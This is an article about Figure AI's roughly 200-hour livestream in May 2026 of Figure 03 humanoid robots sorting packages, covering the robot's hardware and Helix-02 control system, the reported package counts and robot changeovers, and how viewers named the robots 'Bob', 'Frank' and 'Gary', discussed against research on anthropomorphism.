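# Figure AI's May 2026 livestream of package-sorting humanoid robots and its audience

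## The company, the robot and the sorting task

On 13 May 2026 the Californian robotics company Figure AI began livestreaming a humanoid robot placing packages on a conveyor belt on X and YouTube. The company had planned a single eight-hour shift, but the broadcast ran for about 200 hours, according to Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. During that time, viewers named the robots, Figure made name tags to match, and news outlets in many countries covered the event.

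Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and is its chief executive. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) profiles him as a serial founder rather than a roboticist by training. His earlier ventures include the recruitment marketplace Vettery and Archer Aviation, which builds electric air taxis. Figure designs its own hardware and trains its own neural networks. Adcock told Bloomberg that the company was making 60 to 70 robots a week around the time of the broadcast, in an interview The Star ran as *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026).

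Press reports usually value the company at about $39 billion. That valuation dates from September 2025, when Figure announced more than $1 billion in commitments from investors, according to Demaitre's *Figure AI passes $1B with Series C funding toward humanoid robot development* (2025). It is a "post-money" valuation, meaning that it includes the new cash, and it reflects what private investors agreed to pay rather than a stock market price. Figure named Parkway Venture Capital as the leader of the round and the chipmaker Nvidia as one of the other investors. By October 2026, Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026).

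### The Figure 03

The robots on screen were all Figure 03s (F.03 for short), the third-generation model that the company launched in October 2025. The robot has roughly the build of a slim adult. The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* lists its height as 1.68 metres, its weight as 60 kilograms, its carrying limit as 20 kilograms and its walking speed as 1.2 metres per second. Foam and washable fabric cover much of the body because Figure designed it for homes as well as warehouses.

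The hands matter most for handling packages. A data sheet at Humanoid.guide lists 20 degrees of freedom for them, meaning 20 independent ways their joints can move. Each palm contains a camera, so the control system still has a view of the object when an arm or the package blocks the cameras in the head. The soft fingertips spread contact over a larger area, and the sensors inside them register forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure developed these sensors itself after finding that the ones on the market would not survive real use. They are meant to distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to slip, before the object falls.

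The battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and should last five hours, according to Notebookcheck, but Adcock spoke of four-hour cycles in the interview during the broadcast. A robot recharges wirelessly by standing on a mat and drawing 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet. At that rate a full charge takes at least 70 minutes, so a single robot cannot work around the clock, but a small group can take turns. According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Figure kept one robot at the belt while two others stood on chargers behind it. The turns could be much shorter than the battery allows. Alan Timm, a hobbyist whose messages Messerschmidt (2026) forwarded in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, noted a swap every hour on the first day and guessed that the robots also needed time to cool down.

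### Helix-02

Helix-02 is the neural-network system that controls the robot. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary words into movements. The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Helix-02, which Figure presented in January 2026, controls the whole body.

The legs make the problem harder because the robot's balance changes when it lifts something, and its reach changes when it steps forward. Engineers have traditionally written separate controllers for walking and for handling objects and switched between them, so the robot walks, stops, stabilises, reaches, grasps and walks again. This switching is slow and fails easily. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a different arrangement, in which three layers run at the same time but at different speeds.

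System 2 is the slowest layer. It interprets the scene and any spoken or written instructions, then sets a sequence of goals, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". It does not plan footsteps or finger positions. It passes each goal to the next layer as a latent, a list of numbers that represents the goal.

System 1 controls the robot's movement by computing a target for every joint in its body 200 times a second. Its inputs are the goal, images from the head and palm cameras, readings from the fingertips, and proprioception, which is the robot's running measurement of its own joints.

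System 0 makes the body follow those targets without falling over. It runs a thousand times a second (1 kHz), so it can issue five rounds of motor commands for each new set of targets from System 1. The network is small, with 10 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In rough terms, System 2 would hold the goal of getting packages onto the conveyor belt with the label down, System 1 would steer the hands around a particular padded envelope, and System 0 would shift the robot's weight as the arm stretches out.

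The training statistic that Figure quotes most prominently, over 1,000 hours of human motion data, applies only to System 0. Engineers first converted recordings of moving people to fit the robot's joints. The network then learned to reproduce the motions in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, with varied physical conditions so that the result would carry over to real machines. This taught it to move like a person and stay upright, but the recordings need not have involved packages. The handling skill came from demonstrations by human operators, which the January post does not quantify.

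Figure also stresses on its website that Helix runs "on board and in real time", meaning that the robot itself does the computing, without a remote server. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes two low-power chips inside the robot, one for planning and one for the fast control loop. Onboard computing is practical because a control loop with five milliseconds per step has little time for a round trip to a data centre. The Figure 03 still has a fast radio link, which it uses to upload data for later training.

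In January, Figure demonstrated Helix-02 by having a robot unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reload the machine and start it. The robot completed this sequence of 61 actions in four minutes without human help. When the robot launched a few months earlier, a person had to start the wash and step in if the robot dropped something, according to the video that accompanies *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* (Perrigo, 2025). The dishwasher task tested whether the robot could handle a variety of actions, whereas the work Figure chose for May repeats one short cycle thousands of times and mostly tests whether the machines keep going.

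### The task

*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026) describes a robot with a chute on its left, where packages slide down, and a conveyor belt on its right. The robot finds the barcode on a package, picks the package up, turns it barcode-down and places it on the belt before taking the next one.

The robot does not sort packages by destination, because it puts them all onto the same belt. In a working warehouse, a scanner further along reads each barcode and other machinery routes the package. The robot's job is to position each package so that the scanner can read its label. If the scanner reads from below, for example, it will miss a label on the top or side, and somebody will have to handle the package again. Members of the hobbyist mailing list who watched the broadcast could not see where Figure's scanner was. Timm supposed it was at the end of the conveyor, and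 another member thought it was probably underneath.

The packages make the job hard for a machine. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, an early account of the same kind of work from 2025, lists the difficulties: packages vary in size, weight and stiffness, soft bags change shape in the hand, and the system has to decide when and how to grasp each item while more keep arriving. Soft bags are also hard to simulate, which limits how much a robot can learn about them in simulation.

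By Adcock's own estimate, humans take about three seconds per package, and he says the robots now match that pace. This equals 1,200 packages an hour, or 9,600 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* repeated the three-second figure with the qualifier "apparently" and noted that some commenters doubted the robots were anywhere near human speed.

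### The one-hour video of 2025

In June 2025, Adcock had already posted an unbroken video of about an hour in which a Figure 02, the previous model, did much the same sorting work. The Rundown's *Figure 02 now sorts like a pro* said the video was not "a thrill a minute" but praised the robot for neither overheating nor losing precision. The robot handled rigid boxes, flat envelopes and soft plastic mailers. It also patted down wrinkled mailers so that the barcode lay flat, which its network had learned from human demonstrations without being explicitly programmed to do so.

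*Scaling Helix*, Figure's technical post accompanying the video, reports an average of 4.05 seconds per package, down from about 5 three months before, and correct label orientation about 95% of the time, up from about 70%. The detailed results give these figures for different versions of the network. One version had a 94.4% success rate but took 4.31 seconds per package. A larger version took 4.05 seconds, with an accuracy that Figure puts only at "above 92%". At 4.05 seconds per package, a robot would handle nearly 900 packages an hour and, if 92 to 95% came out right, would leave roughly 45 to 70 with the label facing the wrong way.

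The same post shows that the improvement came partly from more training data and partly from changes to the network's inputs. Increasing the amount of human demonstration from 10 hours to 60, with the network otherwise identical, cut the average time per package from 6.84 seconds to 4.31 and raised the success rate from 88.2% to 94.4%. An early version with a single camera view misjudged its grasps and often stood idle because it could not register how long it had been waiting. Stereo vision fixed the grasps. A short visual memory then stopped the robot from turning over bags it had already turned, which saved another half second per package. Adding a record of the robot's recent positions and a measure of contact force stopped it from standing idle.

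By May 2026, a new robot with a new control system took about three seconds per package, down from about four, which meant about a third more packages per hour. It is less clear whether accuracy had also improved. Adcock told Bloomberg that the goal was a 90% success rate when packages flip for scanning. Figure had reported a higher rate for the older robot a year earlier, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

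### Teleoperation

Teleoperation is the control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance. Typically the operator wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's hand movements. It is a legitimate technique, and surgeons and bomb-disposal teams rely on versions of it. But a demonstration under remote control shows only that the robot's body works, because the operator supplies the perception and judgement.

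Figure also uses teleoperation for training. Teleoperators provided the demonstrations for its early package work, and the company discarded their slow and failed attempts before training the network on the rest. Figure found that it could compress a movement planned by System 1 into less time, and that with a 50% speed-up the robot handled packages faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. At higher speeds the motions became too imprecise. A robot trained this way can still be autonomous, meaning that no person controls it while it works, and Figure claimed that its robots were autonomous throughout the broadcast.

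Viewers cannot easily check such a claim, because a robot looks much the same on video whether it is controlled by a chip in its torso or by a person in the next room. Figure labels its Helix-02 videos "fully autonomous, not teleoperated", and Adcock gave a similar assurance about the launch film when the Figure 03 appeared. The Decoder pointed out at the time that every demonstration so far had come from the company itself. There were also specific reasons for wariness. Del Rey (2025) had examined in *Fortune* how far Figure's work for the carmaker BMW matched the impression given by Adcock's comments and the company's videos. Merritt (2026) wrote in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that a household robot from the rival company 1X "still needs help" with its chores. An unbroken live broadcast prevents a company from filming many attempts and publishing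 only the best, but it cannot rule out a hidden operator, and some viewers suspected one almost from the start.

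## 12 to 14 May: the challenge and the first day on air

The broadcast grew out of an argument on social media. Scott Walter, a simulation specialist who co-founded Deneb Robotics in 1985, argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full eight-hour shift without human help. Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." When challenged to "Prove it", he answered, "Texting the film crew, livestream tomorrow." RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* recounts the exchange. The broadcast began on 13 May, so the promise dates from 12 May. According to Glitchwire (2026), Walter also wanted the robots to match human speed. In an Interesting Engineering report excerpted by Human Progress, Adcock later said that the run began as a response to this challenge.

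Eight hours is a natural threshold because warehouses organise work in shifts. If somebody must free a stuck robot every half hour, the warehouse still has to pay that person for the whole shift. Outsiders had little evidence about runs of this length. The unbroken video of June 2025 lasted only an hour. Figure had reported a 20-hour run at BMW's plant in 2025, but RoboHorizon notes that the company gave few details about how autonomous the robots were.

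A Figure 03 cannot work for eight hours on one battery, so Figure had to use several robots. On 13 May, Adcock promised "a team of humanoid robots" working "a full 8-hr shift at human performance levels", as quoted in The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). Walter's condition concerned human help, not the number of robots, so a relay arguably meets it as long as the robots manage the changeovers themselves. But a customer would then have to buy several robots to do one person's job.

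### The start and the set-up

The broadcast probably started between about 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. Californian time on 13 May, based on Alan Timm's messages to the RSSC robotics mailing list. Timm posted the YouTube link at 11:01 that morning, according to the copy of the thread that Messerschmidt (2026) forwarded in *Fwd*, and attached a screenshot with the time 10:17 in its file name. Two days later, at 9:27 a.m., Timm wrote that the robots were approaching 48 hours. In Seoul, it was already after 1 a.m. on 14 May when the broadcast started, which may be why Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* gives 14 May as the first day.

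The robots worked at Figure's headquarters. Humanoid.guide, summarising Business Insider, places the headquarters in San Jose, while The Machine Herald, relying on Humanoids Daily, places it in nearby Sunnyvale. Neither names a customer whose packages the robots were handling.

Anyone could watch for free on X or YouTube. The video showed the robot at the belt and the two on their chargers, and Figure overlaid a clock of total running time and a package counter, according to El Output's *Humanoid robots working live 24 hours a day on warehouse tasks*. The working robot picked up light plastic-wrapped items with one hand and steadied larger boxes with both. It leaned forward to reach packages that were too far away.

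Figure announced no cuts in the stream. Timm posted a YouTube link on the first morning, and Messerschmidt shared the same link nearly a day later, which is consistent with a single continuous broadcast. On X, Adcock began a new post on 14 May with "Day 2 is Live".

The investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop, which kept bringing the same packages back to the robot. Timm had guessed as much on the first afternoon. The counter therefore measured how many times a robot handled a package, and the same padded envelope could be counted many times. This makes little difference to a test of endurance, since the arms and hands do the same work either way. It matters more for judging how well the robots cope with variety, because a robot in a working warehouse would keep getting packages it had never handled. Figure did not disclose how many packages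 were in the loop or what mix of types it had chosen.

### How the robots changed places

In the Bloomberg interview that The Star carried, Adcock said that when a robot's battery runs low, it normally signals for a replacement automatically, then walks away from the belt to charge while another robot takes over.

A robot with a software or hardware problem also leaves the work area by itself and another takes its place, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*. For smaller problems, Helix-02 starts an automatic reset at the belt. Adcock said this happens when a robot gets stuck or when the control system goes "out of distribution", meaning the situation is too unlike its training, and he told viewers to expect an occasional reset. Mishra (2026), in *US AI firm livestreams humanoid robot running full 8-hr shift*, reported that the robot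 briefly got stuck a few times before carrying on. Figure counted only events that stopped the work as failures, which excluded these episodes and any dropped or wrongly placed packages.

Reports of how long each robot worked before a changeover range from one hour to eight. Timm noted one hour, Adcock and Heise said a battery lasts four hours, and Asia Business Daily wrote that three robots worked eight-hour shifts.

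The eight-hour figure makes sense as a daily total for each robot, because three robots sharing 24 hours equally would each work eight hours, however often they swapped. It cannot be the length of an unbroken turn at the belt, since the longest battery life Figure has claimed is five hours. El Output made a related mistake when it credited a single robot with the whole team's count of more than 17,000 packages in about 13 hours.

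Adcock's four-hour figure is how long a battery lasts, so the robots' turns could have been shorter. Timm's figure comes from watching the robots change. Timm reported it at 2:03 p.m., roughly four hours into the broadcast, when four-hour turns would have produced at most one changeover. It seems unlikely that Timm mistook that for a swap every hour, but Timm had the video running in the background while working and was describing only the first afternoon.

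Timm's main explanation for the short turns was that the battery lasted only an hour under this workload, which conflicts with the four-hour figure. If four hours of sorting empty the battery, one hour uses about a quarter of it, and the charger can replace that in less than 20 minutes. A robot working one hour in three would have two hours to recharge. Even with four-hour turns, two robots would be enough, because a full charge takes a little over an hour. The battery figures therefore explain neither the hourly swaps nor the third robot. Timm's other suggestion, that the robots needed to cool down, is more plausible, and Figure may also have wanted a spare.

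Most likely, the robots swapped about once an hour on the first afternoon and none of them worked an eight-hour shift without a break. Whether they kept to hourly turns for the rest of the run is uncertain.

On the afternoon of 14 May, after the first 24 hours, a robot called Rose replaced one called Frank on the team. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, therefore counted four robots, up from three in earlier reports. Timm could find no explanation for the change. If Frank had a fault, the replacement followed the maintenance procedure Figure had described, and the sorting did not have to stop. But a record of zero failures for the team could then include a breakdown of one of its robots.

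### Past the eighth hour

The planned shift ended at around 6 p.m. in California. According to El Output, Adcock then announced during the broadcast that the robots would continue until they had worked for 24 hours. TechRadar also reported a plan for 24 hours. Heise, writing after the run ended, gives the first extension as 20 hours. The earlier reports are probably right, since both appeared while the extension was news.

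Once the robots had passed 24 hours, Adcock explained the decision on X: "After zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going." He called the longer run "uncharted territory". This is consistent with his earlier claim that Figure's robots worked eight-hour shifts every day. If so, the planned broadcast repeated something the company had already practised, and the real risk began when the run continued into the evening.

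Adcock also warned, "We haven't had a failure yet, but statistically we probably will at some point." Even a small hourly risk adds up over a long run. A team of robots that failed at random once every eight hours on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure, so one clean shift is weak evidence of reliability. The same team would have only about a 5% chance of completing 24 hours without one. By continuing, Figure made the result much harder to attribute to luck. But a team that failed once a day on average would also have about a 37% chance of getting through the first day, and that failure rate would matter to a warehouse operator.

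### The package count

Ticong (2026), in *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, reported over 22,000 packages sorted after more than 17 hours. Sources differ on the 24-hour count. Jungco and Humanoid.guide, both drawing on Interesting Engineering, give more than 28,000. AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), which summarises Business Insider, gives more than 30,000.

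The lower figure seems to have been out of date. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock notes humanoid robots have sorted over 28000 packages continuously* reports that Adcock gave the count of 28,000 when the robots still had two hours to go. Later articles then attached it to the 24-hour milestone. The other counts point the same way:

| Time on air | Packages | Approximate average per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
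| 8 hours | over 10,000 | 1,250 | El Output |
| 14 hours | nearly 18,000 | 1,290 | El Output |
| over 17 hours | over 22,000 | 1,290 | Ticong |
| about 22 hours | over 28,000 | 1,270 | Traders Union |
| 24 hours | over 30,000 | 1,250 | AI Brief |
| about 26 hours | 33,137 | 1,270 | The Machine Herald |

If the robots had handled only 28,000 packages by hour 24, they would have needed to double their pace to reach 33,137 by hour 26. At the steady rate in the table, they would have handled about 30,500 by hour 24.

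An average of 1,270 packages an hour is one every 2.8 seconds, including time lost to changeovers and resets. This is slightly faster than the three seconds Adcock gives for a human worker, so by that measure the team also met Walter's condition about speed. The average doesn't account for accuracy, and Figure did not publish the share of packages that landed with the label facing the wrong way. A person who took a little longer but placed every label correctly might be more useful.

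The counter was also Figure's own, and Ticong points out that no independent body had audited the demonstration. But Timm did not think the company was inflating the total, and wrote on the first morning that the counter was "if anything" missing packages.

### A suspicion and a retreat

The mailing-list thread is useful because Timm wrote during the broadcast, without knowing how long it would last. In the first message, Timm found the robot fast, praised its grip and wondered how to teleoperate multi-fingered hands to collect training data. The robot reminded Thomas Messerschmidt of Marvin, the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous brain and gets menial jobs.

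By 2:03 p.m. Timm had become more suspicious. He advised the others not to expect anything spectacular, because in Figure's place he would have "prerecorded it just to make sure there were no surprises". He was guessing at what a careful company would do, and cited no sign of editing.

Shortly after eight the next morning, Timm wrote, "Holy smokes I may have to take back the 'prerecorded' comment." The robots had been running for nearly 24 hours and were now wearing name tags. Timm did not say why he was reconsidering, but the tags are good evidence against an old recording, because viewers had come up with the names during the broadcast. The length of the run also weakened the objection, since Figure could only have prerecorded 24 unbroken hours of sorting if its robots could sort for that long. Neither point rules out a short transmission delay.

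When Messerschmidt forwarded the thread to the HomeBrew Robotics Club on 14 May, members discussed whether the job needed a humanoid at all. Marco Walther thought it did not, because the workstation looked permanent. He suggested fixing two-armed robot torsos on both sides of the belt and mounting stereo cameras above it. He estimated that this would nearly double the output, with less complexity and no batteries. Karim Virani replied that the broadcast was "just a repeatability test", though an impressive one. He thought humanoids were meant for the next place along the line, where nobody has installed dedicated machinery and the temporary worker has called in sick. Walther's design would be useless there. But the broadcast did not require the robots to show they could do such a job either, because they only moved between the conveyor and the chargers.

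## 13 to 16 May: how viewers named the robots and Figure added name tags

On the first day, the hobbyists on the mailing list had no names for the robots. In messages on 13 May, Alan Timm mentioned nothing that would distinguish one robot from another, but already wrote "he" rather than "it". When Timm wrote again the next morning, the robots were wearing name tags.

### Who named them, and when

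Viewers came up with the names, and Figure then put them on tags. Fox News, Glitchwire and Humanoid.guide all report this order, but their accounts are probably not all independent. Humanoid.guide took its account from the website Interesting Engineering, and the Fox article shares so many details with that account that both may have the same origin. Still, Timm's messages fit that order.

Nobody has identified who came up with the names Bob, Frank or Gary. The reports mention only "viewers" or people "online", so it isn't clear whether the names started in the YouTube chat or in replies on X. One person may have proposed all three, or each may have started as a separate joke that caught on.

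The earliest trace of a name may be a comment that Glitchwire quotes without a time: "Frank the tank, 10k packages!" The team's total passed 10,000 at around 6 p.m. on 13 May, so Frank had a name by that evening if the viewer was reading the on-screen counter. If the viewer was crediting Frank alone, the comment must be later. At the team's average pace, one robot needs nearly eight hours at the belt to handle 10,000 packages, which takes about a day if it works a third of the time. The evening of 13 May seems likelier, because viewers could see the team's total but would have had to work out Frank's share themselves.

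Press reports narrow down the timing a little. Ticong, writing more than 17 hours into the broadcast (around 3 a.m. in California), used no names, though a reporter could easily leave out a joke from the chat. The caption of Benzinga's *Live Streaming Robots*, a video posted after more than 20 hours, mentions "two humanoid robots nicknamed Frank and Gary". At 8:11 a.m. on 14 May, in the thread that Messerschmidt forwarded, Timm told the list that "the CEO slapped name tags on them". Timm had spotted a Frank and a Gary but missed the third name. Figure therefore probably added the tags between Timm's message on the afternoon of 13 May and this one, sent about 22 hours into the broadcast. Timm's wording suggests that Brett Adcock attached them personally, but "the CEO" may just have been a casual way of referring to the company.

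The first dated use of all three names is Adcock's post on X on 14 May: "Watch humanoid robots Bob, Frank, and Gary running 24/7." Glitchwire reproduces the post with the date but not the hour, so it may have come before or after the tags. Either way, Figure adopted the audience's names as its own labels in less than a day.

### One name, one machine

The robots looked alike, and according to Glitchwire, Figure said it had delivered more than 350 of the third generation. The company could have swapped one for another at any changeover without the audience noticing. Each name tag identified one robot, so viewers could now see which robot was replacing which.

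*Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper The Financial News, describes Frank slowly walking up, standing behind Gary and taking over when Gary's shift ends. The name tags made it clear that one robot had relieved another. One of the article's screenshots shows Gary at the belt and Frank waiting behind. It probably dates from 14 May, since Frank left the team that afternoon.

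Rose took Frank's place. On 15 May, in the thread that Messerschmidt had joined on the first day, Timm reported that Gary was "still going strong", Bob was "still holding his own" and Rose was "doing just fine". Without name tags, Frank's departure would have looked like any other changeover. Timm would have had no reason to wonder about it, and Jungco would have had no obvious way to count a fourth robot.

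It is less certain that viewers also named Rose. Heise credits them with naming all three robots it lists, Bob, Jim and Rose. But Figure was already using name tags when Rose joined. If Rose arrived at the belt wearing one, someone at Figure had chosen the name, perhaps from suggestions in the chat.

Jim's arrival is harder to date. After about 110 hours, which would be late on 17 May, The Rundown Robotics' *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing* listed "Jim, Bob, Frank, Gary, and now Rose". Timm's roll call two days earlier doesn't include Jim, so the simplest explanation is that Jim joined after it. But Timm also wrote that Bob had been "tagged in on day 1", a phrase from tag-team wrestling, so Bob may have replaced an earlier robot on 13 May, possibly Jim. Or Timm may only have meant that Bob had taken a turn.

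The name Frank reappeared on 21 May, when Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* reported a robot with that tag at the belt and noted that the tags made changeovers visible. It may not have been the same robot, since a tag could be moved to another machine and no report mentions a serial number that viewers could have checked. This would matter to anyone using the names to work out how many hours a single robot had lasted, but hardly to someone who just wanted to follow Frank.

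There were also robots outside the cast. Timm enjoyed seeing one "just pass by in the background doing who knows what".

### The live chat

Much of the chat was jokes about work. Emmet Cole, a science communicator, wrote about the broadcast in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). He quotes viewers who told the robots to "take a cigarette break" and to "reconsider your life choices". One used the anti-capitalist slogan "eat the rich". Nothing suggests that Figure passed the chat on to the robots, so the jokes were for other viewers. Messerschmidt's joke about the gloomy robot Marvin was similar.

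Other people treated the broadcast more like a sport. "Frank the tank" is a cheer for a package total, and The Rundown Robotics described an audience "rooting for" the robots by name. The newsletter also compared the stream to ASMR, quiet, repetitive videos that people watch to relax.

Some viewers commented on their own prospects. The Financial News opens with one such comment, "Guys, we're cooked", and its headline refers to part-time warehouse work at Coupang, a large South Korean online retailer. Another commenter predicted that such jobs "will disappear into legend now". A third found the robot's movements so human that they were "creepy". The newspaper took these comments as signs of real fear, but also called some of them self-deprecating jokes. The wording alone doesn't show how frightened anyone was, because people can joke about losing a job while worrying about it.

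Journalists picked out all these lines, presumably because they were funny or alarming. The lines show what some people wrote, but they are poor evidence of how common each attitude was. The Financial News also mixes the live chat with comments on message boards, where people may have seen only a clip. To find out whether jokes outnumbered fears, someone would have to sort a sample of messages from the whole chat.

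### Cole's reading

Cole calls the chat "a case study in anthropomorphism", which means treating a thing as a person. When a humanoid robot does repetitive labour, Cole argues, people quickly fall back on the "moral and political vocabulary of work" and judge its errors harshly. Cole thinks people interpret robots through the social roles they seem to occupy. The same article mentions Gabi, a humanoid that a Buddhist community in Seoul initiated as an honorary monk, and Stewie, whose owner bought it a seat on a passenger flight. On this view, a company can suggest how the public should see its robot but can't control how people see it.

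The quotations fit Cole's description well. Workers get cigarette breaks, which machines don't need, and "eat the rich" puts the robot in the working class. Reporters used similar language. The Financial News called Gary a "part-time worker", and Fox News wrote that the three names sounded like "the guys working the late shift". Cole also claims that the human form and the repetitive work cause this response. A handful of comments from one broadcast cannot test that claim, but research on other robots can to some extent.

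The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, is a useful comparison because it works on its own and looks nothing like a person. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, studied how owners lived with theirs and concluded that a feeling of intimacy with the robot made cleaning more enjoyable. Of 30 owners, 21 had named their Roomba and 16 called it "he", according to Gizmodo's *Roomba Driving Owners Crazy with Anthropomorphic Robot Love*. Some cleaned the floor beforehand to make the robot's job easier.

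So people will name a machine that doesn't look human, but they do seem to need it to act by itself. According to the US National Science Foundation, the researcher Jodi Forlizzi compared households that received a Roomba with others that received an ordinary stick vacuum. The two cleaned about equally well, but only the Roomba changed people's routines, and some owners talked to it while it worked. One woman, who called hers Manuel, explained that "it has a personality". Forlizzi attributed the difference to the Roomba's autonomy.

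Colin Angle, a co-founder of the Roomba's maker iRobot, gave an explanation closer to Cole's. In Jezebel's *Everyone Names Their Roomba. What Would You Name Yours?*, he suggested that people name the robot because it "works hard for you" and deserves some recognition. Angle was speculating, and he had an interest in flattering the product. He also recalled a customer who refused a replacement for a defective Roomba, saying, "No, I'm not sending you Rosie," a choice Frank's followers did not have when Rose took over.

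The human form may change the role people assign to a robot. According to the Associated Press (2007), some owners treated their Roombas "like trusted pets". The viewers in Cole's examples treated Figure's robots as colleagues who might want a smoke or a better job. This fits Cole's wider point about social roles, but the comparison is loose. The Roomba owners also lived with their machines and benefited from the cleaning, while the viewers watched strangers' machines do a job that some of them feared losing.

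Cole's claim about errors gets less support. Beki Grinter, a co-author of the Roomba study, told the Associated Press that owners were "more willing to work with a robot that does have issues" because they liked it so much. Reactions to mistakes in the broadcast were not always harsh either. The Financial News remarked that Gary "occasionally made mistakes like a person" but mostly worked as hard as a human would. Affection could explain the Roomba owners' tolerance, but a viewer who has just tuned in hasn't had time to grow fond of the robots.

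### An experiment with a robot called Frank

The Roomba studies observed people who had already chosen to name something, so they cannot separate the effect of a name from the affection that prompted it. Separating the two requires assigning names at random. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) came close to doing this in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, with a robot coincidentally called Frank.

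The researchers recruited 101 people and used a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. Each participant watched the toy for a while. The experimenter then fixed it in place on a magnet, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike it. The researchers measured how long people hesitated, reasoning that someone who felt for the robot would take longer. They recorded a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had measured.

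Some participants saw the toy moving beforehand and others saw it lying still. In each group, a third got no story. Another third read a text that began, "This is Frank. Frank is really friendly but he gets distracted easily." The rest read that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had been behaving oddly since.

| What participants read | Average hesitation |
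|---|---|
| No story | 3.53 seconds |
| Frank's story | 5.44 seconds |
| The story of the nameless object | 6.06 seconds |

Both stories made people hesitate longer than no story. The results were only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested only for an effect in the expected direction. The two stories did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the case that the name caused the hesitation. The experiment also had no group that was given only a name, which is all that a tag provides.

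The broadcast could also give a robot a history. Someone who watched for hours knew that Frank had worked through the first night and then disappeared, which is much like the history the researchers wrote for the nameless toy. Frank's name let viewers attach that history to one robot. A viewer who tuned in for two minutes would have seen only the name tag.

Movement also complicates the comparison. Among people who had seen the toy lying still, those who read a story hesitated for 6.45 seconds on average, against 2.58 for those who did not. Among those who had seen it moving, the averages were 5.05 and 4.44 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. Figure's robots moved almost constantly, so a direct comparison would predict a weak effect. But Darling and colleagues suspected that the toy's simple scuttling had disappointed people who had just read about its lively character. They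 cite an earlier experiment by Paepcke and Takayama in which people judged a robot more favourably if they had expected less of it. A Figure 03 turning over a padded envelope looks much more like a worker called Frank than a Hexbug does, so its movement may disappoint viewers less. The same idea could explain the harshness that Cole noticed, because viewers may judge a dropped package more severely when a robot's human name and body have raised their expectations.

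People also differ in how strongly they respond. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and those who scored low for 3.55. Darling told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that the name and backstory had "a huge effect on the high-empathy people". But the paper calls the correlation between compassion and hesitation moderate, at 0.37 among people who had seen a still toy and read a story. If the broadcast's viewers varied in the same way, those who cheered for Frank in the chat may have been the most susceptible, and many others may not have cared what the robot was called.

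The participants stood next to the toy, and Darling and colleagues warn that watching a robot on video may be different, citing evidence that people are more inclined to treat a robot as a social partner when it is physically present. But video can still evoke some sympathy. In an experiment by Riek and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people watched films of robots being mistreated and then chose which robot they would save in an earthquake, preferring the humanoid robots to the mechanical ones. This supports Cole's emphasis on human form better than anything in the Roomba research, although the films showed cruelty rather than package handling.

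More recent work has also looked at whether a robot can make people care about other people. *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity*, a 2025 study in people's homes, had a robot share human stories with participants to build empathy for the people in them. The study used stories rather than name tags, but the idea fits the chat quite well, because a joke about a robot's cigarette break is also a joke about the people who do this job now. Fox News thought the names made it harder to ignore what would happen to those workers.

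This research can't explain why viewers chose those names or how sincerely they meant them. In the experiment, the researchers introduced Frank to each person separately, whereas people in a public chat see one another's comments, and a name can spread because it is funny or because everybody else is using it. Viewers also had a practical reason to want names, since the robots looked the same.

### Two views of the tags

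The tags were Figure's friendly response to a joke viewers had started. Fox News thought this "small human touch" made the demonstration easier to follow, and it plainly did so for changeovers. The tags also made a robot's absence easier to notice, which Figure might not have wanted. Once viewers knew Frank, they could see that Frank had gone and ask whether something had broken.

Plain numbers would have exposed it just as well, though. Human names don't help viewers check anything more about the machines, but they may add sympathy. Grinter described the commercial appeal in 2007, saying that if a design is emotionally engaging, "it doesn't have to be as reliable." A later study by Sung, Grinter and Christensen, *Pimp My Roomba*, gave 15 households a kit for customising their robot, building on a theory that a maker's design choices can encourage people to personalise a product. Figure's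 name tags might work in a similar way, by acknowledging the audience's joke and encouraging newcomers to join in. The Rundown Robotics called the broadcast partly a sales pitch.

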